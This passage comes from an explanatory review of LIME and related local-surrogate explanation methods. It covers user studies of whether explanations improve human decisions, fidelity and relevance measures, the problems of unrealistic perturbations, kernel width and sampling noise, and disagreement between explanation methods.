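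LIME on tabular data was the only clear success among ten combinations of method and data type. That result needs some caution, because if none of the ten had any real effect and the tests were independent, at least one result this strong would still turn up about 13% of the time.

One of the film reviews shows how LIME's list of words can mislead. The model rated a sentence about a "bittersweet film" as positive. LIME listed five words, each with a weight below 0.04, added to a baseline of 0.91. A reader would conclude that none of these words mattered much. Hase and Bansal then changed three of them, and the prediction flipped to negative.

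The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. LIME was among the two highest-rated methods on both kinds of data, but higher ratings were not associated with more correct predictions. Developers therefore can't tell whether explanations work by asking users to rate them.

González and colleagues criticise this design, arguing that people can't learn a model's behaviour from so few examples and instead predict the answer they believe is right. In their own experiment, the explanation stayed on the screen while participants made their predictions. One of the models answered questions about a text by picking the first occurrence of the question's last word. Without explanations, participants predicted its answer only 16% of the time, although they saw the actual answer after every question. When the ten most influential pieces of the text were highlighted, they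 predicted it 58% of the time with one gradient method and 69% with another. But the highlights narrow down where the answer is, so participants could do well without understanding the rule.

Because tests with people are slow and expensive, some researchers now use language models as participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these participants can predict a model's output without using the explanation. Language models can also be much better at the task than people. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model acting as a participant distinguished AI-generated text from human writing with 76.4% accuracy, while human participants were close to chance.

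### Deciding together with the machine

An operator needs to know when to reject the model's output, not how to predict it, since it is already on the screen. The usual test is whether a person with the model's advice is more accurate than either the person or the model alone, and whether explanations improve that accuracy further.

Many early studies seemed to show that explanations help people judge a model. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the machine in these studies was far better than the people. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time and the machine 87.0%. People with the machine's help reached 74.6%, so using the machine alone would have given the best result.

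Bansal and colleagues, who included Ribeiro, therefore chose cases on which the machine was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged beer reviews or book reviews, or answered questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, the machine was right 84% of the time and unaided people 82%. People who saw the machine's recommendation and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw LIME's highlights for the recommended answer reached 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results were similar on the other two tasks, although the law questions came with explanations written by experts instead of LIME's.

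On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the machine was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects cancel out in the averages. The explanation therefore increased *overreliance*, which means following the machine when it is wrong. But on the book reviews, accuracy on the machine's errors rose by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those errors were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on the machine less.

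They also tried showing the case for both answers whenever the machine's confidence was low. People then agreed with its doubtful recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, explain why there was so little to gain. An explanation is computed from the input and the model's output, so someone who could see both and knew exactly how they relate to the right answer would learn nothing more from it. Real people fall short of that ideal, so an explanation can help them by drawing attention to something they missed. With the beer and book reviews, people had already picked up nearly everything the explanations could have told them about the right answer.

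The fake hotel reviews left more room for improvement because people did poorly on them. Guo and colleagues re-analysed that study and estimated that LIME highlights gave a gain of 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words gave a gain of 7 points, and the two margins of error overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than LIME's choice of words, such as closer reading.

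### Trials and meta-analyses since 2025

The best current estimate of the average benefit of explanations is close to zero. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of classification tasks. Machine advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no help, and by 0.09 over the same kind of advice without explanations, the latter based on 7,706 participants. In Bansal and colleagues' beer test, where scores had a standard deviation of five to six percentage points, an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would be about half a percentage point.

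The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 and no longer statistically significant in those with a low risk. For explanations that list or highlight influential factors, as LIME's do, Haag's estimate was 0.11. The estimates for other types of explanation were lower, but the differences could be due to chance.

Telling people the right answer after each case may matter more than the type of explanation they get. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies, only ten of which gave this feedback. They compared the performance of people and machine working together against that of whichever did better alone. With explanations but no feedback, the combination was worse by 0.31 standard deviations. With both, it was better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes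 zero. People need to find out which advice was wrong before they can learn that a certain kind of explanation goes with wrong advice.

None of the 74 studies randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between them could be responsible. Bansal and colleagues gave participants feedback after every review. The participants beat the machine, but they did just as well when they saw only its confidence score. Feedback may be necessary for explanations to help, but it isn't always enough.

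Results from medicine are also mixed. Among 13 studies in the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Some evidence suggests that explanations do not always cause overreliance. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of radiology reports, readers who were wrong at first moved towards the right answer after seeing the machine's explanation of its own wrong answer, perhaps because it made them reconsider their reasoning.

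*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found no such correction. Participants saw the machine's prediction first and the explanation afterwards. When the prediction was wrong, their accuracy was 33.67% both before and after they saw the explanation. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%.

The largest recent gain comes from explanations designed around how people decide. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, participants who read only the text were right 50.2% of the time. With five other kinds of explanation, accuracy ranged from 51.2% to 55.2%. With explanations from a language model trained with data on human decisions, it reached 63.8%, mostly because people became better at recognising AI-generated text. This is good evidence that explanations can be made more useful, but it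 doesn't establish that they describe what drove a model's output, as a surrogate is meant to do.

When there is time, it may be better not to show people the machine's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a procedure in which a person and a machine judge each case separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. This was more accurate than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. For expert dermatologists, adding explanations to the machine's advice did not improve accuracy, while the separate judgments raised it by three percentage points. The procedure did worse on the fake hotel reviews, where people were hardly better than chance, and it requires a second person to be available.

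## How faithful is a local surrogate to the model it describes?

A local surrogate can match its model closely on one set of inputs and badly on another, so a fidelity score means little unless the report states which inputs it covers. In the braking example, the same formula has a squared error of 0.002 for the situation the car was in and 0.032 for an empty, dry road. If the inputs are badly chosen, an explanation that misdescribes the model can still score well, and even a reader who understands it perfectly will draw the wrong conclusion.

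### Choosing the inputs

Burger writes the choice of inputs into the definition of the error:

D(g, f) = E[(g(X) − f(X))²], with X drawn from μ

This is the same squared mismatch between surrogate and model as before, where E is the average. The new symbol, μ (mu), is the distribution of inputs over which someone wants the two to agree. In practice, a tester draws a few thousand inputs from μ, runs the model and the surrogate on each, and averages the squared differences.

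A surrogate may need to hold for inputs unlike the perturbations LIME used to fit it. If a vehicle brakes at a dark band on the road, a supervisor deciding whether to override the brakes needs a surrogate that holds for the same stretch of road without the band, or with a real obstacle in its place. A developer looking for faults may want it to hold for more unusual inputs too.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that no surrogate can match a model closely in every neighbourhood unless the model is as simple as the surrogate. If even the best linear formula is off by d at its worst input, then every linear formula is off by at least d at some input, and some neighbourhood includes that input. For the braking model, d is 0.1, because no choice of weights brings the error below 0.1 in all four situations. Han and colleagues conclude that looking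 for the "best" explanation is futile without naming a neighbourhood.

A neighbourhood can also be too small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) point out in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that if it contains only the input itself, a surrogate can have perfect fidelity by always repeating the model's output for that input, but the reader learns nothing from it. At the other extreme, a simple surrogate that matched the model everywhere could replace the model. The paper doesn't name an ideal size, and Burger argues that no single neighbourhood suits every purpose.

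Published fidelity scores are hard to compare because they cover quite different sets of inputs. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures fidelity on perturbations generated around the input. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses 50,000 synthetic points within a fixed radius. In an experiment with LIME, Burger used the 50 most similar real records that neither the model nor the surrogate had been fitted to.

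Some scores called "fidelity" don't compare the surrogate with the model. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports better "local explanation fidelity" than LIME's, but its scores measure how well the highlighted words match those that human annotators marked as reasons. An explanation that correctly revealed a model's reliance on "Posting" to detect atheism would score badly. The paper used only texts that the model had classified correctly, but this doesn't remove the problem, since a model can be right for a bad reason.

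LIME's own R² has a different weakness because the software computes it on the same perturbations used for the fit. Han and colleagues warn that a formula can fit a small sample well by accident. The risk is small with ten factors and 5,000 perturbations, but it grows if someone uses fewer perturbations to save time. In that case, it is worth checking the formula on a few hundred new ones.

### Errors close to the decision

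Most of a neighbourhood usually lies some way from its centre, so an average over the whole neighbourhood mainly describes its outer part. Burger tested how much this matters on a standard artificial problem, in which a small neural network learns to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Burger picked 50 places where the network was almost undecided, giving each class a probability between 0.49 and 0.51, and drew 3,000 random points around each place to fit a surrogate and another 4,500 to test it. The surrogates were logistic models, which pass a linear formula through a curve that keeps the output between 0 and 1.

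| Distance from the decision | Share of test points | Squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.054 |

The overall figure is the average of the regional ones, weighted by the share of points in each region:

0.043 × 0.109 + 0.174 × 0.084 + 0.783 × 0.044 ≈ 0.054

The region closest to the decision contributes less than a tenth of the total error, so perfect surrogates there would have lowered the overall error only to 0.049. At the 50 places themselves, the surrogates missed the network's probability by 0.19 on average, so a surrogate might give 0.3 or 0.7 where the network gave 0.5.

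Burger also compared the surrogates with a constant guess, the network's average output over the points used for the fit. On average, the surrogates' squared error was 74% lower than the constant's over the whole neighbourhood, but only 26% lower within 0.3 of the decision. A user who saw the 74% figure would trust the surrogate's account of the decision itself far too much.

The experiment covered one artificial problem with two features, and Burger's surrogates gave every point equal weight, while LIME gives more weight to nearby ones. All 50 places also lay on the boundary between the classes, where the network's output changes fastest, and surrogates may do better deep inside a class. Still, a model is often least reliable when it is nearly undecided, so an operator may well want these decisions explained.

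### Features that matter everywhere

LIME's weighting doesn't fully solve the problem, because by default LIME draws its perturbations of tabular data from the data's whole range. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) trained a random forest on similar crescent-shaped data. For each of three points, they drew the straight line that LIME's surrogate put between the two classes. The forest's own boundary ran in different directions near the three points, but LIME's lines all had similar slopes and followed the boundary's overall shape more than the nearby part. LIME's fidelity was markedly worse within a small circle around each point than within a large one.

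Laugel and colleagues' explanation is that features with a global influence hide those with a local one. For example, the distance to the vehicle ahead affects a braking model's output on almost every road, while a hard shadow may affect it only when the sun is low. Most of LIME's perturbations would then carry information about distance, and few would carry any about the shadow. LIME could therefore rank distance first even when the shadow triggered the braking.

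Narrowing the kernel, an obvious remedy, doesn't create any more nearby perturbations. Laugel and colleagues compared this approach, using the best-performing width for each data set, with their own method. Their method searches outwards from the input until it finds a point that the model classifies differently, then draws all its samples around that point. They scored each surrogate on how well it separated the model's two classes very close to the original input, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

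| Data set | LIME | LIME with a narrower kernel | Samples around the nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The narrower kernel helped little, and on the tennis data it did slightly worse than the default. Sampling around the boundary helped a lot, but the surrogate then describes what separates this decision from the nearest opposite one, which is not quite the same as how the model behaves around the input. I expect an operator who has to accept or reject a decision to find the boundary more useful.

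### Inputs that could not exist

When an input is unlike anything in the training data, the model's output is an extrapolation, and LIME fits its formula to many such outputs. Mihaila and colleagues give the example of shortening "The movie was bad" to "movie bad". A classifier trained on ordinary sentences may change its output because of the broken grammar as well as the missing words, but LIME will attribute the whole change to the words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its features, argues that no such method is free of assumptions. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report how they generated perturbations along with the results.

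In tabular data, the trouble often comes from changing related features separately. Burger used medical data in which the mean radius and mean perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. When Burger varied the two independently, 66% of the altered records were further from the real data than 90% of genuine records are. Varying them together cut that share to 12%. For two weakly correlated features, varying them together made almost no difference.

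Preserving correlations doesn't prevent impossible values, however. Burger altered census records with five numerical features: age, education, weekly working hours, capital gains and capital losses. Random changes drawn from a bell curve produced impossible values in 72.9% of the altered records when Burger ignored correlations, and in 73.2% when Burger preserved them. Most of these values were negative capital gains or losses. Both are often zero in the original records, and a bell curve centred on zero gives a negative number half the time, so when both start at zero, at least one becomes negative in three cases out of four.

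LIME's own sampler broke physical limits in only 0.2% of cases, but it was tested on a different set of six features that left out capital gains and losses, so the two figures can't show that LIME's sampler is better. With capital gains in the table and the same settings, it would presumably produce negative capital gains too. Even on the easier features, a test for unusual records flagged 36% of LIME's perturbations, compared with 10% of real records.

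One way to avoid impossible values is to draw whole records from the real cases most similar to the input. This produced none in Burger's tests, but it requires access to suitable data. For text, Mihaila and colleagues use a language model to fill the gaps left by removed words with fluent ones, without changing the rest. Their method needs only 20 altered texts per explanation, but each one requires a call to a large model.

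Burger cautions that unrealistic perturbations don't by themselves prove a surrogate inaccurate. Someone testing how a braking model responds to a faulty sensor may want impossible readings. But it is a mistake to present a surrogate fitted to such inputs as a description of the model's behaviour on ordinary roads.

### The same fidelity with a different top factor

High fidelity doesn't guarantee that a surrogate ranks the right factor first. In another experiment, Burger explained 250 predictions of a random forest trained on the six census features. For each prediction, Burger first fitted a surrogate to 1,500 records drawn from the 150 most similar real ones. Burger then kept LIME's fitting procedure the same and changed only the source of the perturbations. Some versions drew the records again or shuffled columns so that the features no longer went together as they do in real people,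 and the last version used LIME's own sampler.

| Source of perturbations | Top factor changed | Squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Similar real records | (reference) | 0.0064 |
| A second draw of the same kind | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 16.4% | 0.0064 |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 17.6% | 0.0066 |
| All columns shuffled | 20.4% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.0172 |

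Shuffling all the columns changed the top factor in a fifth of the explanations but hardly affected fidelity. Some of these changes are ordinary variation between runs, which accounts for the 8% in the second row. The rest show that quite different lists of factors can fit the model about equally well.

When features are correlated, as sunshine and hard shadows are, a formula that gives all the weight to sunshine can make almost the same predictions on real roads as one that gives it all to the shadow. A fidelity score based on real roads can't distinguish the two formulas, but the difference matters a great deal to a supervisor looking at a shadow. Burger adds that when a model contains interactions or curved relationships, different linear formulas may each capture a different aspect of it, and none is necessarily wrong.

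Using LIME's own sampler changed the top feature in 90% of cases. Picking one of the six features at random would change it about 83% of the time, so the difference looks systematic. The surrogate was also less faithful to the model, with nearly three times the squared disagreement and an average error at the explained input of 0.089 instead of 0.043.

Burger warns that this comparison does not isolate one cause. LIME's sampler differs from the others in how far it spreads its perturbations, which population it draws on, and whether it keeps related features together. The test also favours surrogates fitted to similar real records, because Burger scored all the surrogates on such records. That is a sensible test for explaining decisions about ordinary people, but LIME might do better on a different one.

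### Missing the model's own output

LIME's surrogate may not reproduce the model's output even for the input it explains. That input is only one of thousands of points in the fit, and although it has the highest weight, least squares can leave an error there if doing so reduces the total error. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) notes that LIME does not ensure that the surrogate even puts the input in the right class.

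Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) trained a neural network on each of 16 data sets and applied LIME to ten inputs from each, allowing it five factors and 5,000 perturbations. The surrogate's output differed from the network's in all 160 cases. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average gap per data set ranged from 0.026 to 0.783. In 7 of the 80 classification cases the gap exceeded 1, so the surrogate either gave the wrong class or gave the right class with too extreme an output.

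The set-up probably made the gaps larger. The classification networks output only −1 or +1, and a linear formula fits an abrupt jump between two values badly. LIME normally works with probabilities, which change more gradually.

Koriche and colleagues propose a surrogate that must exactly match the model's output for the explained input, a condition they call *anchoring*. Among the anchored formulas with at most k factors, they look for the one with the lowest average error. Anchoring can reduce average fidelity. On COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, LIME had an error of 0.094 and the anchored formula 0.104. Across the 160 cases, LIME's advantage tended to be largest where it missed the network's output by the most. Choosing between the two by average fidelity would therefore often mean choosing the one that gets the explained decision wrong.

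### Does the decision hold when the named factors hold?

A supervisor who reads "dark band across the lane" will probably assume the car would brake for that band even if other details of the scene were different. Fidelity doesn't directly measure whether that assumption is correct. Koriche and colleagues call this property *relevance* and illustrate it with a loan. Suppose a bank's model approves an applicant, and the explanation names an income of at least $65,000 and a low debt-to-income ratio. If the model rejects 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions, the relevance error is 0.02.

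For a weighted formula, they define the two errors as

fidelity error: F = E[¼ (g(z) − f(z))²]

relevance error: R = E[¼ (f(z) − f(x))², given that g(z) = g(x)]

where x is the explained input and z is an altered copy. The ¼ makes the error 1 when a verdict flips from −1 to +1. The fidelity error compares the surrogate with the model over all the copies. The relevance error looks only at copies for which the surrogate gives the same total as for the original, and asks how far the model's output has moved. Copies that keep all the named factors always qualify, as do copies in which changes to those factors cancel out.

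Computing the relevance error exactly is intractable for large models, so Koriche and colleagues prove a limit on it instead. They make copies by flipping each yes-or-no feature independently, with a probability that depends on a number σ. A larger σ means fewer flips and a tighter neighbourhood, the opposite of σ in LIME's kernel. About 27% of features flip at σ = 1 and about 5% at σ = 3. For an anchored formula with at most k factors,

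R ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^k × F

The proof uses the copies for which the surrogate's total is unchanged. Because of anchoring, that total equals the model's original output, f(x), so the surrogate's error on these copies is the amount by which the model's output has moved. These errors are part of the overall fidelity error, so R can't exceed F divided by the share of such copies. These copies include all those that keep every named factor, and a copy does so with probability at least 1/(1 + e^−σ)^k.

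With five factors, the multiplier is about 4.8 at σ = 1, 1.9 at σ = 2 and 1.3 at σ = 3. A fidelity error of 0.02 would therefore limit the relevance error to about 0.096, 0.038 or 0.026 respectively. The limit is tightest at σ = 3, but it applies to a small neighbourhood, because all five named factors stay the same in 78% of the copies and few other features change either.

A longer list of factors weakens the guarantee by raising the multiplier, which is about 23 for ten factors at σ = 1. In the experiments, though, the anchored formulas' relevance error fell steadily as k rose from 1 to 8, because the better fit outweighed the larger multiplier. A low fidelity error ensures a low relevance error, but a formula with a high fidelity error may still include factors that keep the decision from changing.

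The guarantee doesn't cover LIME, because the proof requires the surrogate to be anchored, meaning that its total equals the model's output at the start. Without anchoring, the surrogate's error on the matching copies no longer equals the change in the model's output. On one cancer-drug data set, LIME's relevance error was 5.22 times its fidelity error, above the limit of 4.79 that would apply to an anchored formula.

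LIME also had a higher relevance error than the best anchored formula on 15 of the 16 data sets, and tied on the other. Its error was typically about 1.3 times as high, but on credit approvals it was 0.043 against 0.007. On the four data sets where Koriche and colleagues varied the number of perturbations, LIME had a higher relevance error even with 100,000 perturbations than anchored formulas fitted to 100. The results varied widely between inputs, and there were only ten inputs per data set, but the direction was consistent. A fast version of the anchored method took 0.055 to 0.141 seconds on a graphics processor, so anchoring need not make an operator wait.

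### Checking fidelity from outside

A company can measure all these errors because it can run its own model on as many inputs as it likes, but the Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract could not. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study what outsiders can learn if they pool their decisions and explanations but cannot query the model themselves. To check one explanation, they need other people whose cases fall in the same neighbourhood. When a model uses many features, the neighbourhoods are often so small that hardly anyone else falls inside, so outsiders would need an impractical number of cases. A company can also build a model for which explainers such as LIME produce harmless-looking explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a trustworthy audit requires more access to the model than customers have.

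An operator can't measure a surrogate's fidelity from one decision and one explanation. Someone has to measure it beforehand on the kinds of input the operator will face, and report separate figures for the cases closest to the decision.

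## Why can one decision get several different explanations?

Two people can run LIME on the same braking decision and get different lists of factors, even though the model hasn't changed. They may have drawn different random perturbations or chosen different settings. If one of them had used another method instead, the two lists might not measure the same thing. Knab and colleagues point out that someone who sees an explanation change can't tell whether the explanation method or the model is unstable.

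### Chance in the sample

With a narrow kernel, hardly any of LIME's random copies keeps a useful weight. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, work through the case of an image with 20 patches and a kernel width of 0.25, which they give as LIME's default for images. A typical copy lacks ten patches, so its weight is

exp(−10 / 0.25²) = exp(−160) ≈ 10⁻⁷⁰

Even a copy that lacks one patch gets a weight of only about one ten-millionth. About 2 in 100,000 copies lack at most one patch, so a run with 1,000 copies will usually include none of them.

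As a result, the weighted errors shrink towards zero while the ridge penalty stays the same size, so the best fit gives every factor a tiny weight. The order of these weights then depends on which copies happened to fall nearest to the original.

Tan and colleagues explained 100 photographs ten times each and compared the top 20 patches between runs. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of patches on both lists by the number on either. With more than 2,000 perturbed copies, LIME scored about 0.4, which means that two lists of 20 had about 11 patches in common. LIME became more stable when they gave all copies equal weight, which suggests that the weighting kernel caused the instability.

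Their remedy, GLIME, samples nearby copies more often instead of giving them more weight. One version keeps each component with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and weights all copies equally. With unlimited perturbations, it gives the same explanation as LIME, but Tan and colleagues prove that the number of perturbations it needs grows far more slowly than LIME's as components are added or the kernel narrows. Another version adds a little random noise to the image instead of hiding patches. Both gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 perturbations.

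The result for the first version is hard to interpret at a width of 0.25. Its formula keeps each patch with a probability of about 0.9999999, so practically all of 400 copies would be identical to the original. Explanations from such a sample could be stable and still contain very little information. At a width of 0.5, about three in ten copies of a 20-patch image would hide at least one patch, which gives the fit much more information.

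The weights also depend on how LIME measures distance. LIME can use the angle between the two rows of ones and zeros (cosine distance) instead of the straight-line distance. At the same width of 0.25, a half-hidden image then has a weight of about 0.25 instead of 10⁻⁷⁰. LIME on images is therefore not always as unstable as Tan and colleagues found. When Lindl and colleagues ran it ten times on each of 100 images, the rankings of the ten most important patches agreed well, scoring 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1.

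The noise can also be small for tables with few columns. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) ran LIME five times with 5,000 perturbations on each of 120 predictions from a random forest trained on census data. The rankings of the 12 features in two runs had a median correlation of 0.944, where 1 means the same order, and the same three features typically ranked highest. KernelSHAP, a related method that divides the prediction among the features, reached 0.997.

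### What the kernel width does

More perturbations don't help if two people have chosen different kernel widths. In the braking example, a copy's weight halved for each missing component. Suppose it falls to a tenth instead. The object's weight in the surrogate is still an average of two drops in the model's score, 0.7 on a wet road and 0.3 on a dry one, but the wet-road drop now counts ten times as much:

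(10 × 0.7 + 0.3) / 11 = 0.664

The same calculation for the wet road gives 0.464. The table shows how the surrogate changes as the kernel narrows. Its last column gives the object's weight when the fit to the four rows includes a ridge penalty of 1.

| Copy's weight per missing component | Kernel width | Object | Wet road | Surrogate's output (model: 0.9) | Object, with ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
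| stays the same | unlimited | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.800 | 0.250 |
| falls to a half | 1.20 | 0.567 | 0.367 | 0.856 | 0.189 |
| falls to a tenth | 0.66 | 0.664 | 0.464 | 0.897 | 0.060 |
| falls to a hundredth | 0.47 | 0.696 | 0.496 | 0.900 | 0.007 |

None of the figures in the third column is a mistake. A wide kernel averages the object's effect over wet and dry roads, while a narrow one approximates its effect on this wet road. The supervisor probably wants the effect on this road, and the narrow surrogate also matches the model's actual output better. But with the ridge penalty, narrowing the kernel shrinks the object's weight toward zero.

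Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, found the same thing when they explained a random forest trained on data about wines. At a kernel width of 0.1, LIME gave every factor a weight of zero. Widening the kernel from the usual 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the factors. They traced the zeros to how the copies were weighted. At 0.1, nearly all the weight lay on the original input, and a constant matches a single point perfectly, so the surrogate could fit it without using any factors.

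LIME can't avoid this by using a smaller neighbourhood, because each component is either on or off, so even the nearest copy differs by one whole component. Gaudel and colleagues therefore propose fading components slightly instead of removing them, and fading them less as the neighbourhood shrinks. The weights then approach the model's gradient, the rate at which its output changes with each component. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the average R² rose from 0.31 with LIME to 0.79 with their method. The comparison somewhat favours their method, since most smooth models are nearly linear over small enough changes.

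Fading doesn't work for every model. The output of a decision tree or random forest changes in steps, so a slight fade usually has no effect and the weights fall to zero again. Fading can't work for text either, because a word can't be partly deleted. The best width also ranged from 0.0001 to 0.02 for three inputs to the same neural network, so a developer can't use one width for every decision.

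The format of the input data can matter as much as the kernel. Patel replaced exact ages with the midpoints of age bands, without retraining the model. In all six versions, KernelSHAP's value for age changed more than it did between two runs on unchanged data, in one case 59 times as much. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. LIME's weight for age changed by more than its run-to-run noise in only two versions, partly because LIME was already noisier.

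### Where the weights settle

With enough perturbations, LIME's weights do settle down. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out where, for a simplified version of LIME on tables. They assumed a linear model, replacement values drawn from a bell curve, and no ridge penalty. As in the package, a component means that a value lies in the same quarter of the data as the value being explained. Their formula for a feature's weight amounts to

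weight = slope × (average value inside that quarter − average value outside it)

The slope is how much the model's output changes when the feature rises by one unit. Both averages are over the perturbations and give nearby ones more weight.

The formula has one reassuring consequence: if the model ignores a feature, that feature's slope is zero, so its weight tends to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg tested this on a model with ten features that used only the first two, with slopes of 10 and −10. With 10,000 perturbations and a kernel width of 1, LIME gave those two features weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, and the other eight weights stayed close to zero.

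However, the two features matter equally to the model, and LIME made one look almost three times as important as the other. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the width to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. This happens when the feature's average value is the same for perturbations inside the quarter as for those outside it. Suppose a car is travelling at 57 mph, and its quarter of the data runs from 55 to 65. If the perturbations inside that range average 59 mph and those outside it also average 59, "speed between 55 and 65" gets a weight of zero, even if the model's score rises with every extra mile per hour. By the same formula, the weight is positive on one side of the width where it reaches zero and negative on the other. A supervisor could therefore read that the car's speed counted towards braking or against it, depending on a setting that the display doesn't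 show.

Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that the surrogate's output for the explained input generally differs from the model's, however many perturbations LIME uses. This is consistent with the gaps Koriche and colleagues measured.

Later work covers more realistic cases. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the package's default version and finds that it can produce misleading artefacts for models that split the data into regions, as trees do. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives formulas for word weights and finds that LIME's explanations of linear models and simple decision trees are meaningful. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that if the model is smooth, a patch's weight is close to the sum of its pixels' *integrated gradients*, which average the model's gradient along a path from a blank reference image to the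 real one. So the choice of reference, such as black or grey, affects the explanation even without sampling noise.

### Different methods, different lists

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 22 said they almost always compared several explanation methods on the same prediction. Twenty-one had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which factors ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign. All but one said the sizes of the weights were not comparable between methods.

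Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k factors that two explanations have in common. *Rank agreement* counts a shared factor only if it is in the same position on both lists, and *sign agreement* counts it only if it pushes the output in the same direction in both. Rank agreement can be zero even when feature agreement is 100%, as when one list reads A, B, C, D, E and the other reads E, A, B, C, D.

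The researchers compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use the model's gradients. To rule out sampling noise, they increased the number of perturbations until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, or used far more than earlier work recommended. On COMPAS, which has seven features, the methods agreed fairly well about the top five. This is weak evidence of agreement, because two random selections of five features from seven have 71% in common on average. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two full rankings tended to run in opposite directions for some defendants.

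Disagreement was worse on news articles, where every word is a feature. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 positions held the same word. But when LIME and KernelSHAP explained images using the same patches, their feature agreement was 95% and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. For two gradient methods that ranked individual pixels, the correlation was 0.001. Agreement therefore depends heavily on how many pieces there are to rank.

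A newer comparison, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), shows that a stable method can still disagree with the others. On a data set about German borrowers, LIME was the most stable of six methods. Three versions of SHAP agreed on the ten most important features, but LIME's top ten included only six of them. The data set normally has 20 features, in which case two top tens chosen at random would share five on average.

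Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When people disagreed with an explanation, their reasons usually had little to do with the model. A third of the reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and about another third were that the other explanation better matched the person's intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because it would lead a person to reject the list that names the shadow.

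### Is disagreement a fault?

Methods can disagree because they measure different things. In the braking example, removing the object from the actual scene lowers the model's score by 0.7. LIME gives the object 0.567 with the original kernel. With the empty, dry road as its reference, KernelSHAP would give the object 0.5 and the wet road 0.3. These add up to 0.8, the difference between the model's scores for the actual scene (0.9) and the reference (0.1). All three figures for the object are correct. Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which of two explanations is right is usually badly posed.

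Even when two explanations answer the same question, several short lists of factors may fit about equally well, as in Burger's experiments. If one list names the sunshine and another the shadow, an honest report would present them as tied, for example as "sunshine or shadow". Naming only the shadow suggests more certainty than the data support, and rerunning LIME until the same factor always comes first wouldn't change that.

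Models have a similar problem, since two can be about equally accurate but use different features. *Can we Agree?* (2023) calls this the *Rashōmon effect*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that there may be no true description among such models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) separates this from the problem that Krishna and colleagues studied, in which the model stays the same and the explanation method varies. The distinction matters to a supervisor because, although many models might have fitted the training data, only one of them braked the car, so there is a definite answer to whether it would have braked without the shadow.

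One way to settle such a disagreement is to test the model directly. If one list gives the shadow as the cause and another gives the sun, the software can remove the shadow from the image and check whether the score falls below the braking threshold. This takes one extra query, plus the time to edit the image convincingly. The test won't show how much each factor contributed when several act together, but the supervisor may not need that.

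### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to reduce sampling noise is to use more perturbations, which doesn't make the explanation any longer to read. But in Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of perturbations, so halving it takes four times as many. An image explanation that takes 4.4 seconds would take about 18 seconds with half the error. Drawing better perturbations, as GLIME does, gives the same benefit with less computation.

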